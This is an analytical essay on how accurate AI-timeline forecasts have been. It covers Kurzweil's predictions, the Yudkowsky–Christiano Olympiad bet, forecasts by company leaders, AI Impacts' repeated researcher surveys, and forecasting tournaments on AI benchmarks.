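Armstrong and Sotala's argument from failed predictions has a separate flaw. They found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had a similar spread of timelines to the full set, and inferred that current predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. If one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30 in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, then by 2011 three of the ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the full set even when people's forecasting habits never change. If the timelines are similar, recent predictors must be behaving differently from earlier ones.

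AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years into the future, which is some evidence that predictors were not responding much to developments in the field. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so they provide little evidence about longer periods.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in enough detail to be graded. Armstrong and colleagues split the description into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments. The volunteers counted a statement as correct if it had come true by 2011. A second group of volunteers assessed statements that were not in random order, and Kurzweil commissioned his own counts.

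| Grader | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | Not given | 57% |
| Kurzweil's first count | 102 of 108 (94%) | 6 of 108 |
| Kurzweil's second count | 127 of 147 (86%) | 20 of 147 |

The nine volunteers couldn't classify the remaining 11%. Graders don't even agree on the number of predictions, having counted 108, 147 or 172 in the same book. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. One was that people would harvest unused computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. But the 42% is hard to judge, like the State of AI Report's hit rate, because nobody in 1999 recorded how likely each prediction seemed.

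They were less impressed by the gap between 42% and Kurzweil's own figures for how many of his predictions came true. They concluded that his model, in which computing power keeps growing exponentially, deserves more trust than his judgement. If Kurzweil believes that 94% of his predictions came true, he has little reason to change how he makes them.

### The Olympiad disagreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, publicly gave different probabilities for the same event, which is more useful than making separate predictions. Christiano expects AI to progress fairly smoothly, which makes trends a good guide, while Yudkowsky expects more sudden jumps and thinks progress is harder to predict. They struggled to find questions on which these views led to clearly different forecasts, but by early 2022 they had settled on whether an AI built before the contest would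 win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16% and Christiano less than 8%. Most participants in a forecasting tournament later that year also thought it unlikely.

In 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold.

If Yudkowsky's probability is taken as 16% and Christiano's as 8%, the likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2. An observer who had trusted the two men equally on this sort of question should now give Yudkowsky's view odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, or 0.91, and the observer would have moved only from 50% to 48%. Christiano similarly said that a win for Yudkowsky would be one bit of evidence in his favor (a doubling of the odds), and a loss would be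 about an eighth of a bit against him. Starting from 50%, the observer would need five independent wins of this size to go above 95%.

That calculation assumes one of the two must be right. Suppose the observer had instead given 40% to each of their views and 20% to a third view that put the chance of a gold medal at 60%. Multiplying each weight by that view's probability of a gold medal, then rescaling, leaves Christiano's view at 15%, Yudkowsky's at 30% and the third at 56%. The result favors the third view far more than either of theirs because both men thought a gold medal unlikely.

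The medal is weaker evidence about whether AI advances in jumps, because steady progress at a faster rate than Christiano expected could also have produced it.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the result as a hit for Yudkowsky. At 16%, though, he would have thought it unlikely to happen. His Brier score on the question would be 0.71, better than Christiano's 0.85 but much worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50%.

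### What company leaders predicted

Leaders of AI companies have made some of the boldest short-range forecasts, and they have a motive to do so. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard such claims as marketing that helps justify enormous investment. If a chief executive would make the same forecast whether or not the research was going well, the forecast is not evidence of progress. But chief executives also see unreleased models, so their forecasts shouldn't be dismissed without checking how accurate their past ones were.

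In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations that Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes as "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." Taylor graded this "false in the relevant sense" at the six-month mark, on the grounds that a share of lines of code is not a relevant measure. A reader agreed that Amodei was probably wrong, but thought the true figure might be pretty high. The quotation doesn't specify whose code he meant, and a prediction about Anthropic's code would be very different from one about all the code in the world.

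Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more guarded. In January 2025 he wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" (listed in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). He added that these agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, might "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. A few months after the end of 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity", with Anthropic's Claude Code alone earning more than $2.5 billion a year.

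Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has made the least guarded predictions. In 2024 he wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", and when asked in May how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). By November 2024 he had moved AGI to 2026, according to Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure". Taylor graded the 2024 forecast mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

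Musk's predicted date has stayed about a year away. Similarly, Amodei expected something like AGI in two to three years in 2023, and in 2025 he still thought it quite likely within two to three years. Repeating the same timeline can be reasonable for someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, as with the forecaster at 3.4%, but it is much harder to defend for someone who says it will arrive "for sure" by a given date.

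### Late by months, or simply wrong

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had resolved five of its eleven forecasts. It judged only the Olympiad medal forecast correct and the others wrong, including those by Amodei, Altman and Musk. A month later, Todd concluded that company leaders had been too optimistic, but "only a little", and that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

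These conclusions can both be true, because the ledger checks whether an event happened by the deadline, whereas Todd asks how far off the date was. Three invented forecasts show how much this matters:

| Forecast | Outcome | Grade at the deadline | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 6 months | Happens after 5 months | Hit | 1 month too slow |
| Within 6 months | Happens after 15 months | Miss | 9 months too fast |
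| Within 15 years | Happens after 2 years | Hit | 13 years too slow |

Grading forecasts only by whether the event happened by the predicted date counts the worst of these forecasts as a success. This method favors people who allow plenty of time over people who expect things too early, so the most optimistic forecasters can have the worst record even when progress is unexpectedly fast.

In 2024 Aidan McLau, an online AI commentator, gave a 60% probability that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked this false. An AI solved one of these problems in September 2026, about nine months after the deadline, when most AI researchers had expected it to take decades. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called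 "pure fantasy". The Millennium Prize solution came 14 months after Schmidt spoke, so a strict grader might mark his forecast false, but he was far closer than Marcus.

Todd's allowance is still generous. It lets a forecast take up to three times as long as promised to come true, which adds up to a year to a six-month forecast and up to ten years to a five-year one. Even the one-year delay would have been expensive for a company that had fired its programmers on Amodei's timetable. The allowance fits Altman's forecast about agents quite well, but Musk's "smarter than any single human" forecast is too vague for anyone to say how late it is.

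Graders can also replace the claim with something easier to measure. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was obvious deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against Hinton's advice but weak evidence about whether AI reads scans better than people do, because hospitals might keep hiring radiologists for other reasons.

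### What archives of predictions leave out

Much of what leaders say is too vague to grade. Altman wrote in February 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI are coming into view", and no event could show this to be false. Words such as "may" and "could" also make predictions hard to grade. Inhumain marks Altman wrong for saying in 2023 that AGI could arrive by 2025, while acknowledging that he hedged. A grader has to choose between reading "could" literally, to mean only that the probability is above zero, and reading it as a listener probably would, to mean that the probability is well above zero.

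A stated probability would remove most of this difficulty, but few forecasters give one. Taylor graded twelve forecasts about 2025 and judged one correct, one partly correct and ten false or mostly false. Only McLau's was quoted with a probability, so readers can't tell from the tally whether the forecasters were overconfident. Another forecaster replied that he had given about 75%, and that Taylor had marked him wrong too soon because his deadline was February 2026.

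The people who compile archives of predictions choose which ones to include. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* contains six predictions from four people, all failures because it only accepts failures. AI Forecast Ledger includes successes, but it collects the most prominent predictions, and Schmidt's is not among its five settled cases. Five cases would be too few to estimate a hit rate even in a random sample, since one hit in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 72%.

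Public predictions come from a selected group even before anyone compiles them into an archive. Taylor notes that people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely to expect AI to be impressive soon. AI Impacts estimated the size of this effect by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, who answered because they were asked. About half the surveys gave later dates than the statements, by roughly a decade. This selection may also have affected predictions in the field's early years. All six public predictions from before 1980 in the AI Impacts data put AI less than 30 years away, whereas the median in an early survey of 63 researchers by the computer scientist Donald Michie was 50 years. However, the survey seems to have offered no options between 20 and 50 years.

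## Repeated surveys of AI researchers, 2006 to 2024

Repeatedly asking a selected group the same question should show whether opinion has moved, whereas an archive of predictions includes only people who volunteered them. But researchers running the early surveys asked different groups different questions, and only the surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016 are similar enough to compare directly.

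### The surveys in order

At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, known as AI@50, 123 people answered a poll on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 23 chose a date within 50 years, 50 said it would take longer, and 50 said it would never happen. The median answer was therefore "more than 50 years".

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, and published it in 2016 as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median 50% date was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences, 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the field's 100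 most-cited authors. The median for all 170 respondents was also 2040, partly because the AGI group was the largest and gave the earliest date.

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), defined HLMI much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. Because the definitions differ, the move from 2040 to 2061 doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

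Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 authors from the same two conferences in 2019 and got a median forecast of 2060 for HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that they had reworded many of the questions. Their HLMI only had to beat the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier target should have an earlier date, so it is odd that theirs was almost the same as the 2016 survey's. They also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but this group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

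AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey almost word for word in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results and compares them with the earlier ones.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years away |
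| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | Machines beat the typical worker at over 90% of tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The forecast date changed by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which looks like no change. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) preferred to count the years remaining, which had fallen from 45 to 37. Six of those eight years are the time that passed between the surveys.

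The respondents' real change of mind was somewhere in between. In 2016 they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, so perhaps 6% within six. When six years passed without it, they should have removed that 6% and rescaled the rest. This would have moved the median to the year by which they had originally given a 53% chance, about three years after the original median of 2061. The median moved slightly earlier instead, so they had probably seen somewhat faster progress than they expected. That is a small response to a period that included GPT-3, but their 2061 forecast may already have allowed for some acceleration, since 65% of the 2016 respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first.

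AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### How the answers become one date

Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats that AI Impacts assigns at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance that the event has happened to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will have happened within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

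Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This gives a curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that set its shape. Three points usually don't all lie on such a curve, so the fit is approximate. Finally, they average the heights of everyone's curves in each year. The "median date" is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, which can be quite different from the date the median respondent would give.

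Both steps involve judgement, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-analysed the survey with these choices in mind. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50. Their 50% date has to come from the fitted curve. A gamma curve that fits the answers closely crosses 50% after about 70 years. A lognormal curve, another common choice, fits them equally well and crosses 50% after about 74. But the gamma curve reaches 90% after about 250 years and the lognormal after about 550. The choice of curve therefore matters much more far from the answers people gave than close to them. Neither curve allows for the answer "never", which Müller and Bostrom did offer as an option.

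Averaging can matter more. Take three forecasters who each think the event has a constant chance of happening in any year, with medians 15, 20 and 200 years away:

| Method of combining | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the median forecaster's date | 20 years |
| Average the three curves and find where the result crosses 50% | About 30 years |
| Average the three median dates | About 78 years |

Answers to these surveys are skewed toward late dates. Müller and Bostrom's survey asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Among the 100 most-cited authors, the median answer was 2050 and the mean was 2072. In the Greek group, the median was also 2050, but the mean was 2097. The means were later because nobody could name a date in the past, while a few people could name one thousands of years ahead.

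Averaging the curves is a reasonable compromise because one extreme sceptic can't shift the result by centuries. It also helps the study of updating, because the height of the averaged curve in a given year is an average of probabilities. If the same people answered each survey and updated rationally, the martingale property would apply to this average probability, but not to the median date.

The format of the question also affects the forecasts. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, while the fixed-years answers gave a 50% chance by 2057. The survey assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held the same views on average. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and they weight the two equally to get the headline date of 2047.

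### Testing the 13-year jump

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. New evidence or a change in who answered could have caused this. The probability curve could also be so flat that a small change in probability moves the median by many years. The difference between question formats does not explain the shift, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years.

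In 2022 AI Impacts invited only authors from NeurIPS and ICML to take its survey, and in 2023 it added authors from three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues checked whether the added venues affected opinion and found no notable effect.

A change in who chose to reply is harder to rule out. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers and 15% took part, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. A constant bias would shift every survey's forecast date equally, so it couldn't produce a jump. But the bias may have grown if ChatGPT's success made enthusiasts more eager to answer an email about "the future of AI progress".

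The differences between groups of respondents suggest how large such an effect could be. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were less likely than average to reply. Even if none of them had replied in 2022 and only they had replied in 2023, the date would have moved by only about 11 years. A more ordinary change in the regional mix could explain a year or two.

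The flatness of the curve explains much more. In 2022 the averaged curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, and a smooth curve through those two points puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at about 35%. A year later the respondents put it at 50%. The odds had therefore risen from about 0.54 to 1, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of a little under 2. The 10% date moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

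Researchers had plenty of evidence to justify a revision of that size. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Other answers also moved as one would expect if respondents had reacted to news. AI Impacts asks a separate random group when all occupations will be automated, and that forecast moved 48 years earlier. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, forecasts for 21 moved earlier and forecasts for 11 moved later. The average forecast moved one year earlier.

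The one-year shift for tasks and the 13-year shift for HLMI are closer in proportion than in years, because most of the tasks were less than ten years away to begin with. If respondents expected a task by 2030 when surveyed in 2022, and by 2029 when surveyed in 2023, the wait fell from eight years to six, or by a quarter. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by a little over a third. The HLMI shift was most likely a real but moderate change of mind, which looks dramatic because the headline gives it in years.

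Researchers revised their forecasts slightly over the six years to 2022 and moderately over the next year, when most of them could try a capable chatbot for themselves. The moderate size of the second revision makes the small size of the first seem less strange.

### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts asks about full human-level ability in two ways. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks. Another 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

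| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

These dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The chance that AI can do all occupations by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance that it can do all tasks. But a smooth curve through the two dates for occupations gives only about a 16% chance by 2047, compared with 50% for tasks.

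AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different researchers, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. But if every researcher held consistent views, the averages of the two large groups would also be consistent, apart from sampling error. Sampling error is far too small to explain a gap of 69 years.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Someone who expected a war or an economic collapse could therefore consistently give a later date for occupations. But for this to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to put the chance of avoiding such a disruption until 2047 at no more than 0.16/0.5, or about a third, and hardly any of them can have been that pessimistic.

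More likely, people answer differently once they have thought of examples. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

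The 2116 date also depends heavily on the fitted curves, because it lies 93 years after the survey and respondents in the fixed-years format usually gave no probabilities beyond 50 years. The date has also shifted widely between surveys, from the 2130s in 2016 (about 120 years away) to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecasts apparently moved much later for occupations and slightly earlier for tasks, which makes little sense as a response to evidence.

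In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator thezvi called the 2023 edition "a very large survey full of contradictions". Because of the gap between answers to the HLMI and occupations questions, there is no single date at which AI researchers expect human-level AI. Reports of the survey usually give only the HLMI date, and Grace acknowledged in 2022 that leaving out the occupations question biased the headline. Giving both questions equal weight would move the 2023 median at least twenty years later. If the wording stays the same, comparisons over time are more reliable than the dates, because a quirk of wording should affect each survey in about the same way.

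### Milestones that have come due

AI Impacts also asks when specific tasks will become feasible for AI. AI has now done some of them, so some of these forecasts can already be checked, unlike the dates for HLMI. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each.

In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander scored the 2016 forecasts and compared them with the 2022 survey. He found that respondents in 2022 were still giving future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. Many researchers had evidently not kept up with results outside their own specialty, which is a more basic problem than updating by the wrong amount.

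But the survey's method exaggerates this problem. AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks on the list whether or not it thought AI had achieved them, and a person asked how many years something will take may reasonably assume that it hasn't happened. The fitted gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the median for a task is always in the future, even if most respondents know that AI can already do it. A median one year ahead may therefore mean very little, but a median five years ahead for something AI has already done would be a real error.

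The 2023 respondents expected most tasks to be feasible within ten years. They expected six to take longer:

| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
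| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |

AI reached both mathematical milestones in 2026, about 19 years before the respondents' median date for publishable theorems and 24 years before their median date for famous open problems. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes problem (on the equations of fluid flow) and the Riemann hypothesis (on the distribution of prime numbers), both Millennium Prize problems, among the problems resolved that year with substantial help from AI.

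A list of long-range milestones that AI has already reached will always make forecasters look too slow, because in 2026 a milestone with a median date of 2050 has either come early or not come yet. A fairer test is how many of the six tasks the respondents should have expected to be feasible by now. If each task had a constant chance of becoming feasible in any year, which is close to the shape of the averaged curve for HLMI, the expected number by the autumn of 2026 is about 0.7. If the tasks were also independent, two or more would have become feasible about 15% of the time. The actual chance is higher, because progress on one mathematical task surely makes progress on the other more likely. Two successes out of six are some evidence that the forecasts were too slow, but not enough to reject the forecasts.

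### The famous open problem

The 2024 survey strengthens the case, because its respondents had seen another year of progress. In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet Todd reports that in December the median estimate for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054, four years later than in the 2023 survey. That difference may not reflect a change in views, because the samples differ and a median of individual answers is not the same as the median of an averaged curve. But there is no sign that the researchers had moved their estimates earlier.

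AI solved such a problem 21 months after the survey. The probability of a solution this early was about 4%, assuming a constant yearly chance and a median of 2054. The task arguably met the survey's definition of feasible even sooner, since a lab that succeeded in September 2026 could perhaps have done so within a year of deciding to try in September 2025.

How much this surprise should count against the researchers depends on what others forecast. The outcome favors a forecaster who gave it a 40% chance over the researchers by a likelihood ratio of 10, but few forecasters gave it such a high chance. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, gave only a 7% chance by December 2027. He explains that he expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights.

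The researchers also misjudged the order in which AI would master different kinds of work. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a house five years before it could prove publishable theorems and ten years before it could solve a famous open problem. When respondents named jobs that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often chose computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 answers, against 56 for healthcare. Faster progress alone would have brought all these dates forward without changing their order. Moving every date forward equally in response to the mathematical results would repeat part of the mistake, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much stronger evidence about theorem-proving than about wiring a house.

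## Forecasting tournaments scored against benchmark results

A forecasting tournament fixes the question, deadline and scoring rule in advance and pays people whose forecasts turn out well. Researchers who answer a survey, by contrast, usually earn nothing for being right, and decades may pass before anyone can check the dates they predicted. Two tournaments, from 2021 and 2022, asked about some of the same AI benchmarks, and the first ran for more than one round. Their results show how far off the forecasts were and whether forecasters learned from their errors.

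### Steinhardt's contest and the first miss

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform where practised forecasters compete for prize money. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks tested vision and two tested language models. The language benchmarks were MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems for which the system has to produce the answer itself.

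| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, far into the upper tail. Ajeya Cotra notes in *Language models surprised us* (2023) that the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would get above 20% on MATH. If their intervals had been calibrated and the four questions independent, there would have been about a 5% chance of two or more misses. But better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the questions weren't independent, and two misses are weaker evidence of miscalibration than the 5% figure implies. The size of the MATH miss is harder to excuse, because the forecasters had expected a score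 of about 52% in June 2025 and AI got within two points of that three years early.

Steinhardt would have done worse than the forecasters. When the forecasts came in, he was surprised that anyone expected 52% by 2025, and he wasn't sure that the top of his own range would have included 50%.

The contest's design may have made the forecasts worse. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which could use any distribution it liked. Even so, AI's score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

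Timing is a better excuse, because the winning model, Google's Minerva, appeared one day before the deadline. Cotra points out that the best published score before it was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been two days earlier. When progress comes in jumps like this, a sensible forecast has two peaks. Someone might have given an 80% chance that no major paper would appear and the score would stay below 10%, and a 20% chance that a paper would raise it to around 45%. Their median would have been lower than Hypermind's, but a score of 50% wouldn't have shocked them. The forecasters' mistake was to give almost no probability to a big jump.

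The forecasters may also have overestimated the difficulty of MATH. Computer science students had scored between 40% and 90% on its problems, which made the benchmark look very hard. Matthew Barnett, replying to Cotra, said that many of the problems proved routine on inspection, and that the students had one hour for 20 problems and no calculator. If he is right, some of the surprise came from misjudging the benchmark, and observers should have revised their views of general AI progress by less than the 38-point miss suggests.

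### Whether the next forecasts had corrected

In the contest's second round, participants forecast benchmark results for June 2023, and they could all see how badly the first round had gone. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), published in July 2022, compares Steinhardt's own forecast with the Hypermind medians at the time.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
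| Hypermind median for June 2023 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median for June 2023 | 73% | 82% |
| Best score, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so his median was slightly too high, and that the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd gave similar forecasts and did slightly better. Steinhardt's two results can't establish that he was calibrated, because a calibrated forecaster has two results in a row land in the middle half of their range only 25% of the time, and someone with needlessly wide ranges does so more often. But they do show that his forecasts, which had been badly wrong in 2021, no longer leaned in the same direction a year later.

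Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour listing ways to improve on Minerva and guessing how much each would raise the score. They also looked at the trend. Progress at the previous pace would have taken MATH to about 85%. A pace 60% as fast, which seemed more likely after such a large jump, would have taken it to 71%. Steinhardt then moved up to 73%, partly because Metaculus was at 74%, and he listed his past underestimates as a reason to go higher.

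Since he had written down his reasons, he could check those as well. Most of the improvements he had listed happened and were about as large as he expected, but he had forgotten that bigger models are usually also trained on more data. The largest single gain, about 8 points by his estimate, probably came from fine-tuning the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, which was a variation on something he had considered.

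The Hypermind forecasters had corrected their forecasts for MATH, and the result now fell within their range. They had hardly corrected for MMLU, where the result was again far outside their distribution. In 2021 they had expected the MMLU score to rise by 13 points in ten months, from 44% to 57%, but it rose by 24. Even so, they forecast a rise of only 5 points over the following year, and the score rose by 19.

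The forecasters had less excuse this time, because Steinhardt had calculated that a model combining the strengths of two existing ones, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would already score 74.2% on MMLU, more than the median Hypermind forecast for a year later. He published this about a month before the Hypermind question closed on 14 August. The forecasters may have corrected their least accurate earlier forecast without applying the lesson, that language models were improving faster than they thought, to MMLU.

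The forecasters may not have reasoned so badly. A reader asked Steinhardt whether the Hypermind figures included old forecasts that people had never returned to update, which would mean that some of the failure was due to neglect. Another reader, who had taken part in the contest, thought that Hypermind's display of current scores might have anchored poorly informed forecasters to low numbers. This reader had skipped the 2022 tournament's MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did, so part of what surprised outside forecasters was already known to a few people.

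### Benchmarks and practical abilities

Cotra reviewed this evidence in August 2023 and concluded that the media were right to call language models' progress surprising, because it had also surprised machine-learning researchers and skilled forecasters. Researchers seemed to be getting better at predicting benchmark scores, but many had still not foreseen what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do.

Her evidence for the second half of that claim is AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Respondents expected it to take years before AI could write a high-school history essay, or beat an expert at answering factual questions whose answers are easy to look up. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. Respondents to the 2016 survey had been reasonably well calibrated overall, though they expected too much progress in robotics and game-playing and too little in language and programming. For example, they expected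 AI to be able to write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm, around 2026, but it could do so by 2021.

Cotra takes the 2022 answers to mean that experts remained conservative even after that year's benchmark surprises. That is a little unfair, because AI Impacts ran the survey in the same summer that Minerva appeared, and many respondents may not have heard about it or thought through its implications. The review also quotes surprised experts, such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who said he had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years. These quotations are even weaker evidence, because people who had expected rapid progress had no reason to announce that they were unsurprised.

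### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger tournament began in June 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They included 80 experts in these fields and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They answered up to 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century.

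*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a four-stage process in which participants first forecast alone, then worked in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated and forecast again. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. Forecasts about 2100 can't be rewarded that way, so the Forecasting Research Institute also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the debates barely changed either side's forecasts.

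Minerva came out around the time of the first stage and scored 50% on MATH, but the superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt suggests that some of them had run out of time, and that the experts may have heard about Minerva sooner. By the final stage in October, the superforecasters had raised their forecast substantially. One participant cited Steinhardt's first results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

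The revision still looked too small a year later. In August 2023, Steinhardt judged the 2024 forecasts early by comparing them with the Metaculus crowd's, which drew on an extra year of information. A forecaster's 95th percentile should be exceeded 5% of the time, but Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. It gave 15% and 30% chances that the scores would exceed the experts' 95th percentiles, so the experts were also overconfident, but less so.

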